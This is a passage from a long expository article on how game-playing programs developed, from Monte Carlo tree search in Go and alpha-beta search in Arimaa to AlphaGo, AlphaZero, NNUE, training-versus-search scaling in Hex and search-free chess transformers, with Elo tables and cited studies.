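| A | 30 | 50 | 0.60 | 0.303 | 0.903 | 0.889 |
| B | 15 | 30 | 0.50 | 0.392 | 0.892 | 0.892 |
| C | 8 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.480 | 0.880 | 0.880 |

The program tries move A again. If that playout wins, A's score rises to 0.909 and the program tries A once more. If it loses, A's score drops below B's and the program tries B. Over thousands of playouts, the tree grows much deeper below the good moves than below the others. When time runs out, most programs play the move they have tried most often, since a move with 65,000 wins in 100,000 playouts is safer than one with 7 wins in 10.

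Monte Carlo tree search avoids both of Go's obstacles. The program never has to evaluate an unfinished position, and it can neglect most of the 200 moves without ruling them out for good. Schaeffer and his co-authors, two of whom had helped develop the program Fuego, called it a "know-nothing machine" whose decisions came from random choices and statistics.

The strongest programs added human knowledge to the basic method. By 2013, Couëtoux and colleagues considered human expertise critical for a competitive program. Programs learned small patterns of stones from expert games and used them to decide which moves to try first and to make the playouts more realistic. They also followed hand-written rules, such as capturing when possible. The UCB formula mattered less than this knowledge. The program MoGo even played best without the formula's bonus (with C set to zero) once each playout also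 updated the statistics of moves that occurred later in it.

Adding knowledge to the playouts was surprisingly difficult. A policy that plays better moves can make the whole program weaker, because its remaining mistakes push every playout in the same direction instead of cancelling out. It may also be slower, and programmers aimed to spend about a microsecond on each playout move.

### What more playouts bought

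Couëtoux and colleagues measured how much MoGo gained from extra search by playing it against a copy with half as many playouts, on the full board and on the 9×9 board that beginners use. The Elo gains below are calculated from their scores.

| Playouts | Score on 9×9 | Gain in Elo points | Score on 19×19 | Gain in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 71.1% | 156 | 90.5% | 392 |
| 4,000 to 8,000 | 68.7% | 137 | 84.5% | 295 |
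| 16,000 to 32,000 | 66.5% | 119 | 80.2% | 243 |
| 256,000 to 512,000 | 61.0% | 78 | 58.5% | 60 |

On the full board, a doubling at first added more points than in any of the chess experiments, but the gain then fell steeply. If the gains kept shrinking at the rate between the last two rows, all further doublings together would add only about 140 points. This is only a rough estimate, because it extrapolates from two measurements of one program.

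Segal (2011), in *On the Scalability of Parallel UCT*, ran a similar study of Fuego, playing 1,000 games at each step between a copy with a given thinking time and one with twice as much. Each doubling again helped less as thinking time increased. The evidence for Zen, the leading program of the early 2010s, is anecdotal. An observer wrote in *Computers are very good at the game of Go* that Zen seemed to get stronger with more processor time and that a few more orders of magnitude might make it world champion, a prediction that looks optimistic given MoGo's results.

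In chess, draws explained most of the decline in the value of a doubling. They cannot explain it in Go, because White usually receives a bonus for moving second that includes a half point, which makes a draw impossible. MoGo was also far from perfect play on the full board, so it had plenty of mistakes left to correct.

A better explanation is that more playouts reduce only random error. With 100 playouts, the standard error of an estimated winning chance is about 5 percentage points, and with 10,000 it is half a point. But if the playouts systematically misjudge a position, running more gives a more precise estimate of the wrong number. The growing search tree eventually corrects such mistakes, since the method converges on the best move given unlimited time, but *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* warns that this may take very long.

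In a capturing race, for example, suppose a white and a black group have surrounded each other, neither has an eye, and each has eight liberties that the opponent can fill in any order. A human player can see by counting that whoever moves first wins. If White starts, the race takes 15 plies, and the players can fill the liberties in about 1.6 billion orders, all with the same result. A Monte Carlo program wastes time comparing these equivalent orders, and its playouts rarely carry the race through correctly. Couëtoux and colleagues found that no program of this kind could reliably distinguish a race that needs an immediate move from one that is already decided.

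Random playouts also overrate threats with only one good answer, because the simulated opponent usually misses it and the threat appears to win. Programs therefore played such threats too early, although a strong player may save them for a later fight.

MoGo's developers ran it on 800 cores of a Dutch supercomputer, but a parallel search is usually weaker than a serial one with the same number of playouts. Each new playout should depend on the results of the previous ones, and playouts that run at the same time cannot use each other's results. If all the playouts ran at once, the program would build no tree and would be no better in principle than Gobble.

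### Four stones short of the professionals

Monte Carlo tree search nevertheless improved Go programs more in a few years than earlier methods had in decades. Amateur ranks count down from high kyu numbers to 1 kyu and then up from 1 dan, and each rank is worth about one handicap stone. On a popular online server, the strongest conventional programs had reached 6 kyu. The Monte Carlo program Zen had reached 4 dan by the time *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* appeared, and in November 2013 it held a stable rank of 6 dan, 11 ranks above the conventional programs.

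Results against professionals improved just as quickly at first. In August 2008 MoGo beat a professional with a nine-stone handicap. The smallest handicap in a program's win fell to six stones in February 2009 and to four in March 2012, when Zen beat Masaki Takemiya, a former world champion. Improvement then stalled. Crazy Stone beat another leading professional a year later, again with four stones, and in 2014 Schaeffer and colleagues still used a four-stone win as the measure of the best programs. These are selected wins, some of which came alongside losses, so they overstate the programs' strength.

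On the 9×9 board, the same method reached the level of the best professionals. In August 2009, Fuego beat Chou Chun-hsun, who held the highest professional rank, without a handicap. Programs were still not clearly superior on that board, since Zen lost six games in a row to three professionals in November 2012. The rules and programs were the same on both boards, but fast search with crude playouts could match expert judgement only on the smaller one, which has 81 points instead of 361 and so leaves less room for separate fights and distant consequences.

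### Judging the forecast

Hsu was right about the timing. Google Research's *AlphaGo* recounts that the company's program AlphaGo beat a professional 5–0 in October 2015. In March 2016, less than nine years after Hsu's article, it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of the previous decade. However, Hsu had proposed alpha-beta search on special-purpose chips, while AlphaGo combined Monte Carlo tree search with neural networks that had learned to choose moves and judge positions. His forecast therefore does not show that brute force was enough, because he had estimated when hardware would be fast enough for his own design, and a different design succeeded in that time.

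Some readers already doubted the method in 2007. Numenware's *Can the Game of Go Be Cracked by Brute Force?*, a blog post replying to the article, called Hsu's plan a return to the Deep Blue model and described Monte Carlo search as the most promising direction. Monte Carlo search was the better guess, but without strong learned judgement it was still four stones short in 2014.

Nobody built Hsu's machine, and no Go program of the period came near its planned speed, so AlphaGo's success does not show that the machine would have failed. The difficulties that stalled Monte Carlo programs are also weak evidence against it, because Hsu had planned for some of them. His machine would have stored the result of a local fight and reused it, whereas a Monte Carlo program had to repeat that work whenever the rest of the board changed. Couëtoux and colleagues considered this repetition inefficient,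 and noted that methods that divide the board into separate fights had worked for endgame puzzles and isolated groups. Those methods had not yet worked in a program that plays whole games.

The crucial unknown is how much computation it would take to evaluate a position in which many groups affect one another. Hsu's estimates differ by a factor of a thousand, and the worst case he mentioned is far beyond what any hardware could handle. Only a prototype could have shown where real games fall in that range.

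### Arimaa, a game designed to resist search

Deep Blue's victory prompted the computer engineer Omar Syed to invent Arimaa, a game that people could play with a chess set but that would be harder for computers than chess. A player makes up to four steps per turn, moving pieces one square at a time and pushing or pulling weaker enemy pieces. In 2003, Syed offered $10,000 for a program that could beat the top human players before 2020 (Syed, 2015). The program had to run on ordinary desktop hardware, which ruled out special-purpose machines like Deep Blue.

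The four steps of an Arimaa turn combine into about 17,000 different moves. By the same formula as before, a thousandfold speed-up would let a perfectly ordered alpha-beta search look only 1.4 turns further ahead. Having many moves also makes a game harder for people, but Wu points out in *Designing a Winning Arimaa Program* that an Arimaa position changes slowly, which helps people plan, recognise patterns and remember their judgement of part of the board. Go positions also change slowly, which helps people in the same ways.

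David Wu's program Sharp won the Arimaa prize in 2015 with seven wins and two losses against three strong players. It used alpha-beta search, as chess programs do. Others had tried Monte Carlo tree search in Arimaa without much success.

Sharp dealt with the number of moves partly by learning which ones experts choose. In 2011 Wu trained a statistical model on several thousand games between strong players. The model assigns a positive strength to each feature of a move, such as capturing a horse or defending against a threat. To estimate the probability that an expert would choose a move, it multiplies the strengths of the move's features and divides the product by the sum of the products for all legal moves. If only three moves were legal and their products were 6, 3 and 1, the model would give the first a probability of 60%.

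Wu tested the model on 21,000 positions from games it had not seen. The expert's move was the model's first choice in only 15% of them, but it was among the first 100 moves in 78% and in the top fifth of the ranking in 99%. Sharp could therefore search moves ranked below the top tenth less deeply with little risk. But ranking all the moves took about a tenth of a second, so Sharp could do it only for the position on the board, not for positions deeper in the search tree.

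Wu wrote rules by hand to generate the moves most likely to matter tactically. The rules produced about 3% of the legal moves, and by Sharp's evaluation these were, on average, nearly as good as the moves experts had played. Wu used expert games to find what the rules missed.

Sharp gained about 600 Elo points against its own older versions in the two years before its victory. Wu gives separate figures for only some of the changes:

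| Change | Gain in Elo points |
|---|---|
| Hand-written rules for generating tactical moves | 80 |
| Evaluating how well pieces are placed against weaker enemy pieces | nearly 80 |
| Penalising too many strong pieces in one area | about 35 |
| Allowing for sudden reversals when a player threatens to win | about 15 |

The table omits the learned move ordering because Sharp already had it before those two years. Wu says it still contributed greatly to Sharp's strength, but he does not measure how much. Its indirect effect was probably larger than its direct one, because it convinced him that a program could safely discard most moves and led him to write the tactical rules. The remaining 390 points or so came from many smaller changes and from making the code run faster, so speed contributed even on ordinary hardware.

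Sharp probably improved by less than the 600 points measured in self-play, which also exaggerated improvement in chess. On the Arimaa website, where Sharp also played other opponents, its rating at two minutes a move rose by 370 points between 2012 and 2015.

Sharp's victory in Arimaa also helps to explain why the same approach failed in Go. Arimaa has about 85 times as many moves per turn as Go, yet alpha-beta search succeeded there on a desktop computer. An Arimaa program can start its evaluation by counting pieces, as in chess, and Wu could add the rest of the evaluation by hand. This suggests that evaluation was a greater obstacle in Go than the number of moves. However, the human opposition also differed, since Arimaa players had had 13 years to learn their game, while Go professionals could draw on many centuries of play.

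## How did machines learn the judgement that search lacked?

Monte Carlo programs stalled while still four stones weaker than professionals because they lacked judgement that nobody could write down as rules. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, gave AlphaGo this judgement by training neural networks. A neural network is a formula with very many adjustable numbers, called weights. To train one, a computer feeds it examples, compares each output with the right answer, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error.

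### From human games to a value network

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, began with a policy network, which proposes promising moves in a position. They trained it to predict the human's move in about 28 million positions from games between strong amateurs on an online server. On a million positions not used in training, its first choice matched the human's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier program. They also trained a much cruder policy on small patterns of stones. It matched the human's move only 24% of the time, but it chose a move in 2 microseconds, compared with the network's 3 milliseconds, which made it fast enough for playouts.

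A network that predicts human moves has not necessarily learned to win. The team therefore made a copy of the policy network and had it play about 1.3 million games against earlier versions of itself. After each batch of games, the training program made the winners' moves more probable and the losers' moves less probable. The improved copy beat the original in more than 80% of their games.

The value network estimates who will win from a position. The team first trained it on complete human games, but successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same result, so the network memorised the games. Its average squared error was 0.19 on games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. The team then had the improved policy network play 30 million games against itself, and trained the value network on a single position from each. This time the errors were almost equal, at 0.226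 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

AlphaGo could now score an unfinished position quickly, which no earlier Go program could do well. A single evaluation was nearly as accurate as playing the position out many times with the improved policy network, and it took 15,000 times less computation.

### How a good prior shrinks the tree

AlphaGo uses both kinds of network in a Monte Carlo tree search. The UCB formula in older programs starts by treating all moves alike, so the program has to try each one at least once. AlphaGo uses a formula called PUCT, which takes the policy network's opinion into account from the start. At each position in the tree, the program follows the move with the highest value of

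Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the move's average result so far, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. P is the prior, the probability that the policy network assigns to the move. As in the UCB formula, N is the number of visits to the position and n is the number of times this move has been tried. The constant c was 5 in AlphaGo.

Suppose a position has 200 legal moves and the program has visited it 100 times. The table shows the three moves the program has tried and one of the 197 it has not. An untried move starts with a Q of 0. The last column shows what the scores would be if every move had the same prior of 0.005.

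| Move | Prior | Tries | Average result | Bonus | Score | Score with equal priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 60 | 0.10 | 0.328 | 0.428 | 0.104 |
| B | 0.25 | 30 | 0.08 | 0.403 | 0.483 | 0.088 |
| C | 0.10 | 10 | −0.05 | 0.455 | 0.405 | −0.027 |
| D | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.250 |

The program tries move B, which has done almost as well as A in half as many tries. With equal priors, it would try D or another untried move, then spend most of its next visits on the remaining untried moves. With the policy network's priors, it doesn't try D until the position has had about 1,400 visits, if the other moves' averages stay the same. The program never rules D out, so a long enough search can correct the network's mistake if D is the best move.

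The saving multiplies with depth. If nearly all the visits at every position go to three moves, a search six plies deep follows 729 lines instead of 64 trillion.

When the program reaches a new position at the edge of the tree, it averages the value network's estimate with the result of one fast playout. Otherwise the search works much as in earlier Monte Carlo programs. The original policy network gave better priors than the copy that had learned from self-play, even though the copy was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because humans choose a more varied set of good moves, while self-play training concentrates on a single best move.

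### Better judgement or more machines

Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui, the European champion it beat 5–0, than Deep Blue did against Kasparov. Le Roux (2016) recounts in *Game over?* that David Silver told the news agency AFP the search was "not based on brute force" and was more like imagination. That is fair in terms of the number of positions, but AlphaGo did far more computation for each one. Deep Blue examined about 600,000 positions in the 3 milliseconds AlphaGo's policy network took to process one. The distributed version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui ran on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors (GPUs).

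The team measured how much each source of judgement contributed by removing parts of the program on a single machine, with five seconds a move:

| Parts in use | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Playouts | 1457 |
| Value network | 1655 |
| Value network and playouts | 2077 |
| Policy network and value network | 2177 |
| Policy network and playouts | 2416 |
| Policy network, value network and playouts | 2890 |

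The policy network added 813 points to a program that already had the value network and playouts. Versions without the policy network took their priors from a simpler, pattern-based policy. The value network added 474 points to a program that already had the policy network and playouts. Moving the complete program from 8 GPUs to the 176 of the match version added only 250 points, or about 56 per doubling of GPUs.

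Judgement therefore improved play more than extra machines did, but only once there was enough hardware to run the networks. In a separate test at two seconds a move, AlphaGo gained 557 points when it went from one GPU to two, another 112 with four and another 40 with eight. With a single GPU, the networks presumably could not keep up with the search.

### Learning from its own search

The next version, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how the program started with random weights and was given only the rules. A single network produced both the move probabilities and the estimate of who would win, and the program no longer used playouts.

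The program learned from its own search. For each move in a self-play game, it ran 1,600 simulations, each of which followed the tree to a new position and evaluated it. The search usually found better moves than the network alone, so training adjusted the network's move probabilities towards the share of visits each move received in the search. Training also adjusted the network's estimate of the winner towards the game's actual result. The improved network then guided a stronger search, which produced better examples for the next round of training.

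For each position, training reduces the quantity

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

where z is the game's result, v is the network's estimate of it, π is a move's share of the search visits and p is the probability the network gave that move. (The full formula has a further term that keeps the weights small.) Suppose there are two legal moves, the network gives them 10% and 90%, and the search divides its visits 60% to 40%. The sum contributes 1.42 to the total. If the network had also given 60% and 40%, the sum would contribute 0.67, the lowest possible value. If the network estimated 0.2 and the player won, the squared term adds 0.64.

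After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. Better learning more than made up for having fewer chips, since AlphaGo Zero used 4 TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, and its opponent used 48.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict human moves. It remained better at predicting them than AlphaGo Zero's network, which learned from self-play, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within the first day of training. AlphaGo Zero's judgement also differed from a human's in some respects. It was late to learn ladders, long forced captures that can cross the whole board, which human beginners learn early.

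A larger version of AlphaGo Zero was trained for 40 days. Its network alone, playing the most probable move each time, had a rating of 3,055, close to the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui with 176 GPUs. With five seconds of search per move, its rating was 5,185, so search still added over 2,000 points after training. At the speed of its self-play games, five seconds would allow about 20,000 simulations. That is just over 14 doublings from a single simulation, so each doubling added about 150 points on average.

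### AlphaZero against Stockfish

In late 2017, DeepMind applied a more general version of the program, AlphaZero, to chess, where alpha-beta search had dominated for decades. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported a match of 100 games against Stockfish 8. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, but won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none.

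Many people in computer chess thought the conditions were unfair to Stockfish. Pineta's forum post *Reaction from Stockfish Author (statement)* reproduces the objections of Tord Romstad, one of the program's original authors. He pointed out that each side had exactly one minute per move, so Stockfish could not save time for critical positions, although its developers had put a lot of work into making it do so. The Register's *Checkmate* (2017) adds that in most competitions, human or computer, players get a fixed time for the whole game and divide it up themselves. Romstad also noted that this version of Stockfish was a year old and ran on far more search threads than anyone had properly tested.

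Another complaint concerned Stockfish's hash table, which was one gigabyte. A participant in the forum discussion *AlphaZero Chess is not that strong* calculated that, at 70 million positions a second and 10 bytes each, the program wrote 700 megabytes a second. At that rate, it would have filled the table about a second and a half into a one-minute search.

DeepMind repeated the match under better conditions for the version it published in *Science* a year later, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues. Each side had three hours a game plus 15 seconds a move, and Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as in the 2016 computer championship. AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It also won matches against a newer version of Stockfish, against one with a strong opening book, and from the opening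 positions used in the championship.

The objections had some merit, but AlphaZero still won the second match. Its score fell from 64% in the first match to 57.5% in the second, which cuts its lead from 100 rating points to 52. Part of this drop could be chance, because the first match had only 100 games. chess24 considered the new matches much more rigorous.

AlphaZero also beat Stockfish with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, searching about one position for every 10,000 that Stockfish searched. In shogi (Japanese chess), it won 46% of games against the leading program, Elmo, with a hundredth of Elmo's time and about one position for every 40,000 that Elmo searched. These results are the clearest measurements of how many extra positions good judgement can replace.

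AlphaZero may not have needed less computation than Stockfish. It ran on four TPUs, which Stockfish could not have used, and there is no neutral way to equate computation on TPUs with computation on ordinary processors. On ordinary processors, AlphaZero's advantage may disappear, as it did when Hippke estimated how Leela Chess Zero, a similar program, would perform on an old Pentium.

Silver and colleagues argued in the first paper that their kind of search suits neural networks because it averages many evaluations, so individual errors tend to cancel. Alpha-beta search picks extreme values and can carry the largest error back to the current move. Suppose 100 positions are all level and each evaluation has an independent random error of about 0.1. The average will be off by about 0.01, but the highest will typically be off by 0.25. Earlier chess programs that combined alpha-beta search with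 neural networks had indeed been weaker than those with faster, handwritten evaluation functions. Three years after the paper, however, a small network inside an alpha-beta search proved very successful.

### A small network at high speed

That network is NNUE, short for "efficiently updatable neural network". Programmers first used it in shogi, and Stockfish adopted it in August 2020. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that its developers trained the network on the evaluations of millions of positions at moderate search depth. The network learned to estimate immediately what a search of many positions would find. AlphaGo Zero's policy network learned from search in a similar way, so both programs acquired judgement by searching extensively beforehand and compressing the results into a network.

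NNUE is fast because a chess move changes little on the board. The network's first layer adds up a list of weights for each piece on its square. If there are 30 pieces and each list has 256 weights, computing the layer from scratch takes 7,680 additions. When a knight moves, the program subtracts the list for its old square and adds the one for its new square, which takes 512 operations. A king move can require more work because the weights also depend on where the king stands. The later layers are small, and the whole network runs efficiently on an ordinary processor.

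| Program | Positions per second | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | 200 million | Handwritten formulas on special chips |
| Stockfish 8 | 60 million | Handwritten formulas in software |
| Stockfish with NNUE | over 50 million | Small neural network |
| AlphaZero in chess | 60,000 | Large neural network |

The speeds come from different computers, so the rows are only roughly comparable. On equal hardware, Stockfish examined about half as many positions a second with NNUE as with its old evaluation, according to Copeland in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*. The program still gained at least 80 Elo points in August 2020, according to the Chessprogramming Wiki, and *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* puts the released version about 130 points above its predecessor.

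Those gains already account for the loss of speed. Stockfish's developers later found that running at about half speed made the program roughly 70 points weaker. If the effect was similar in 2020, the new judgement alone added between 150 and 200 points, more than the gain from doubling the speed twice. NNUE's evaluation is much cruder than AlphaZero's, but Stockfish searches so many positions that it can correct many of the errors.

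### The hardware behind the training

AlphaGo Zero used only 4 TPUs in its winning match, but most of the computation came earlier, in training. Its three-day version trained on 4.9 million self-play games, with about 0.4 seconds of search for each move. At 200 moves a game, that is about 12 years of continuous search. To finish in three days, DeepMind must have run around 1,500 searches at once.

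The published hardware and training times allow a similar estimate for the other programs. The last column gives the number of chips multiplied by the time they ran.

| Program | Chips | Training time | Time on one chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2015 version) | 50 GPUs | 29 days | 4 years |
| AlphaZero, chess | 5,000 TPUs | 9 hours | 5 years |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 5,000 TPUs | 12 hours | 7 years |
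| AlphaZero, Go | 5,000 TPUs | 13 days | 178 years |

Chip-years are a rough measure, because a GPU and a TPU work at different speeds. The figure for AlphaGo leaves out the games its team generated to train the value network, and the AlphaZero figures count only the chips that played the self-play games. Even so, the figures show how much computing went into AlphaZero's short training times. Doggers reported in *AlphaZero Chess* that the program shocked the chess world by overtaking Stockfish after only four hours of training. A single TPU would have needed more than two years to do the work of those four hours. The four-TPU machine that played the match would have taken about 15 months to play all the training games for chess, and over 44 years for Go.

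Later programs needed much less computation. David Wu, who had won the Arimaa prize with Sharp, went on to write the Go program KataGo. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), he reported that KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, after 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs. ELF had used thousands of GPUs for two weeks. Wu put the overall saving in computation at a factor of 50.

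Machines learned some of this judgement by getting more information out of each game. A game's result shows only who won, so KataGo also learns to predict which player will own each point of the board at the end. This helps the network work out which part of the position decided the game. KataGo also searches only briefly for most self-play moves, so it can finish more games, and trains its policy on the occasional full searches.

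### Trading training for search

More computation during training reduces the search a program needs during play. Jones (2021) measured by how much in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*. He used Hex, in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board, because changing the board size easily adjusts the difficulty. He trained about 200 networks of different sizes with AlphaZero's method, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, and rated them against a program that plays perfectly on these boards.

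In the range where strength was rising, ten times as much training computation added about 500 Elo points, or about 150 per doubling. This rate was the same for every board size, but each extra row and column multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by seven. Strength rose smoothly, without sudden jumps that might have indicated a key insight.

A player with twice its opponent's computation wins about two thirds of the games, by Jones's rounded figure. He notes that a very simple model gives the same result. In the model, each player draws random numbers in proportion to its computation, and the player with the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws is twice as likely as its opponent to hold the highest number, so it wins two thirds of the time. Jones thought the agreement between the model and his result might be a coincidence. Kaufman guessed the same relationship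 for chess, with each doubling of computation worth 120 rating points.

He then varied the search on the 9×9 board from 1 node to 512. For every tenfold increase in training computation, a program could search about 15 times less during play without losing strength, until it searched only one node. This surprised him, because he had expected search during play to require much less computation than training. His explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them.

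Whether extra training is worthwhile therefore depends on how often people use the program. Suppose one version takes 1,000 units of computation to train and 1 unit for each move it plays. By Jones's figures, an equally strong version trained with 10,000 units would need only 1/15 of a unit per move. The second version uses less computation overall after about 9,600 moves. A program that thousands of people use would soon pass that point, but one built for a single match would not.

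The same rate suggests that learning is far from replacing search in Go, a harder game. AlphaGo Zero would need about 4,500 times as much training to do without its 20,000 simulations a move. That would take nearly 500 years on the hardware that trained it in 40 days. This is only an illustration, because nobody has shown that the rate for Hex applies to Go, or that it holds over such a wide range.

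Later work has confirmed parts of the pattern. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) summarises experiments by Neumann and Gros, who found that strength in Connect Four and Pentago also rises predictably with training computation and network size. A developer can therefore work out in advance which network size will play best for a given amount of training computation. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fitted a curve to part of Jones's data on search during play and accurately predicted the remaining points, but only for one network in one game. All of these games are much simpler than chess or Go, and in Jones's experiments the best programs reached perfect play, which no program is known to have done in full-sized Go.

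### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (the trial-and-error learning that AlphaGo used in self-play), argued in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that researchers keep building human knowledge into their programs, which helps at first but then holds progress back. In the long run, he argued, general methods that can use ever more computation overtake these programs. He named search and learning as the two most important of these methods, and chess and Go were among his main examples.

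AlphaGo Zero is strong evidence for Sutton's argument. It had a higher rating than AlphaGo Master, which used nearly the same method but started from human games and used handwritten features. Chess supports the argument less clearly. Sutton presents Deep Blue as a victory for massive search over human knowledge, but the machine that won the rematch had much more chess knowledge than its predecessor and was about twice as fast.

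The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that human ingenuity had only moved into the design of the networks. Many networks that process images, for example, apply the same pattern detectors everywhere in the image, because people know that an object stays the same when it moves. AlphaGo's networks have this design too, and Silver and colleagues acknowledge that it suits Go, whose rules are the same all over the board. They also used it for chess, which it suits less, and their program still beat Stockfish.

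AlphaGo Zero's developers measured the effect of such design choices by training four networks on the same set of games and testing each with the same search. Using a newer type of network, in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input, raised playing strength by over 600 Elo points. Combining the policy and value networks into one added about another 600. KataGo's fiftyfold reduction in computation is further evidence that better methods can replace a lot of hardware.

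This qualifies Sutton's argument but doesn't refute it, because most of these improvements are general ways of learning from computation and contain little knowledge of Go. His claim is about which methods work best as computers get faster, and people still have to invent them. The methods also would have been of little use without the hardware. With 5,000 chips a thousand times slower than DeepMind's, AlphaZero would have needed a year to learn chess and about 36 years to learn Go.

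## How well can a machine play without searching?

Without search, AlphaGo Zero's network was almost as strong as the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui. Adding search raised its rating by over 2,000 points. Several teams have since tested how well a program can play chess using learned judgement alone.

### A network that imitates Stockfish

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained networks at DeepMind to predict the results of Stockfish 16's searches. They took the positions from 10 million games that people played on the website Lichess and ran Stockfish for 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the player's chance of winning, one for each move. A single processor would have taken 8,864 days, or more than 24 years, to produce them.

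Stockfish scores positions in hundredths of a pawn, so the team converted each score c with the formula

winning chance = 100% / (1 + e^(−0.00368c))

A player who is a pawn ahead (c = 100) has a 59% chance of winning, and a player who is a queen ahead (c = 900) has about a 96% chance.

The networks are transformers, the design used in language models, in which every part of the input can exchange information with every other part. The largest has 270 million weights. To choose a move, the program gives the network the position and one legal move, and the network assigns probabilities to 128 ranges of winning chance. The move's score is the average chance, weighted by those probabilities, so a move with half the probability on 40% and half on 80% scores 60%. The program repeats this for every legal move and plays the one with the highest score.

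Such a program could not rely on memory alone for long, because almost every game soon reaches a position not in the training data. The team also tested the networks on 10,000 tactical puzzles, only about 1% of which started from a position in the training data. The largest network found every move of the solution in 95.4% of the puzzles, and networks with 136 million and 9 million weights did so in 94.5% and 88.9%.

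The program had trouble finishing won games. When every good move has a winning chance near 100%, the network's scores don't show which one makes progress, and the program may move aimlessly until it draws or even loses. The team therefore added a rule for positions where the five best moves all scored above 99%. The program used Stockfish to confirm this and then played Stockfish's choice among the five. Because Stockfish searches, the program relied on search to finish some of its wins.

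Ruoss and colleagues name other limits. The network receives only the current position, so it cannot plan to avoid draws by repetition. It is too slow for computer tournaments, and people who played it many times might find weaknesses to exploit. It was also weaker than Stockfish, and the team could not say whether a larger network would close the gap.

### One network, several ratings

In blitz games on Lichess, the largest network earned a rating of 2895 against people but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three possible reasons. People resign lost positions, whereas programs play on, which gives the network chances to spoil a win. Most people on Lichess rarely play programs, so ratings in the two groups may not be comparable. Programs may also be better at exploiting the network's occasional tactical mistakes.

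The difference between the two groups of opponents probably matters most. Stockfish, given the 50 milliseconds per legal move it used to label the training data, earned a rating of 2713 against programs on Lichess. If ratings were comparable across the two groups, the network would be stronger than the engine it imitates, but Stockfish finished 412 points ahead of it in the team's own tournament.

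Ratings from games against programs also vary widely. *CHSM8* (2026) rated the network at 2505 from games against Stockfish. Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, rated it at 2926 on a scale they tied to a computer chess rating list. The 2926 rating is higher than the network's rating against people, so playing against programs does not by itself explain the low figure on Lichess.

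The rating gap between the network and Stockfish is more consistent. Stockfish led by 636 points in Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, where it had 1.5 seconds a move, and by 620 points on Schultz and colleagues' internal scale, where it had two seconds. With a gap that large, the network should score less than 3% against Stockfish.

Ruoss and colleagues call the network's blitz rating of 2895 grandmaster level. People play well below their usual strength in blitz, while the network does the same computation for each move at any time limit. The rating therefore does not show that the network would match a grandmaster who has hours to think.

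### The strongest search-free networks

The developers of Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) had already trained their own transformers. Lc0 (2024) tested its networks on 1,000 hard Lichess puzzles and found that the latest were significantly more accurate than DeepMind's largest. The newest, BT4, played the move its policy ranked first after a single pass, and did better than DeepMind's network did by scoring every legal move.

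Puzzles are an imperfect guide to playing strength. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) reports that one kind of further training raised a search-free network's puzzle accuracy by a percentage point without making it a stronger player. But Leela's design also did better in games. For *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), Monroe and Chalmers played 1,000 games between each of their networks and DeepMind's largest. With DeepMind's network fixed at a rating of 2299, their own largest network was rated 2347 when it chose a move in one pass and 2385 when it scored every legal move. The single pass took about a thirtieth of the computation DeepMind's network needed per move.

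*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest search-free ratings on this scale. Its network, Leela-CF, has 191 million weights. The table's last column gives the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, assuming 20 legal moves in a position.

| Network | Choice of move | Elo rating | Puzzles solved | Billions of operations per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, 270 million weights | Scores every move | 2299 | 94.2% | 427 |
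| Older Leela network | One pass | 2096 | 82.1% | 12.5 |
| Older Leela network | Scores every move | 2168 | 92.5% | 249 |
| Leela-CF | One pass | 2374 | 93.5% | 7.6 |
| Leela-CF | Scores every move | 2466 | 97.2% | 152 |

Each rating has a margin of error of almost 40 points, so Leela-CF's single pass may be no stronger than the one from 2024, although it takes about 40% less computation. Even its better version would be about 470 points behind Stockfish given 1.5 seconds a move, and should score about 6% against it.

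Part of Leela-CF's advantage comes from the way it represents the board. DeepMind's network reads a position as a line of 77 symbols, whereas Leela's networks handle each of the 64 squares as a unit. Leela-CF also adjusts how strongly squares influence one another depending on the position, so it can connect two squares a knight's move apart as easily as two neighbours. In a test on small networks, this adjustment added 83 points compared with a simpler encoding of the squares. Such gains support Brooks's argument that human ingenuity now goes into designing the networks.

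### How much search remains

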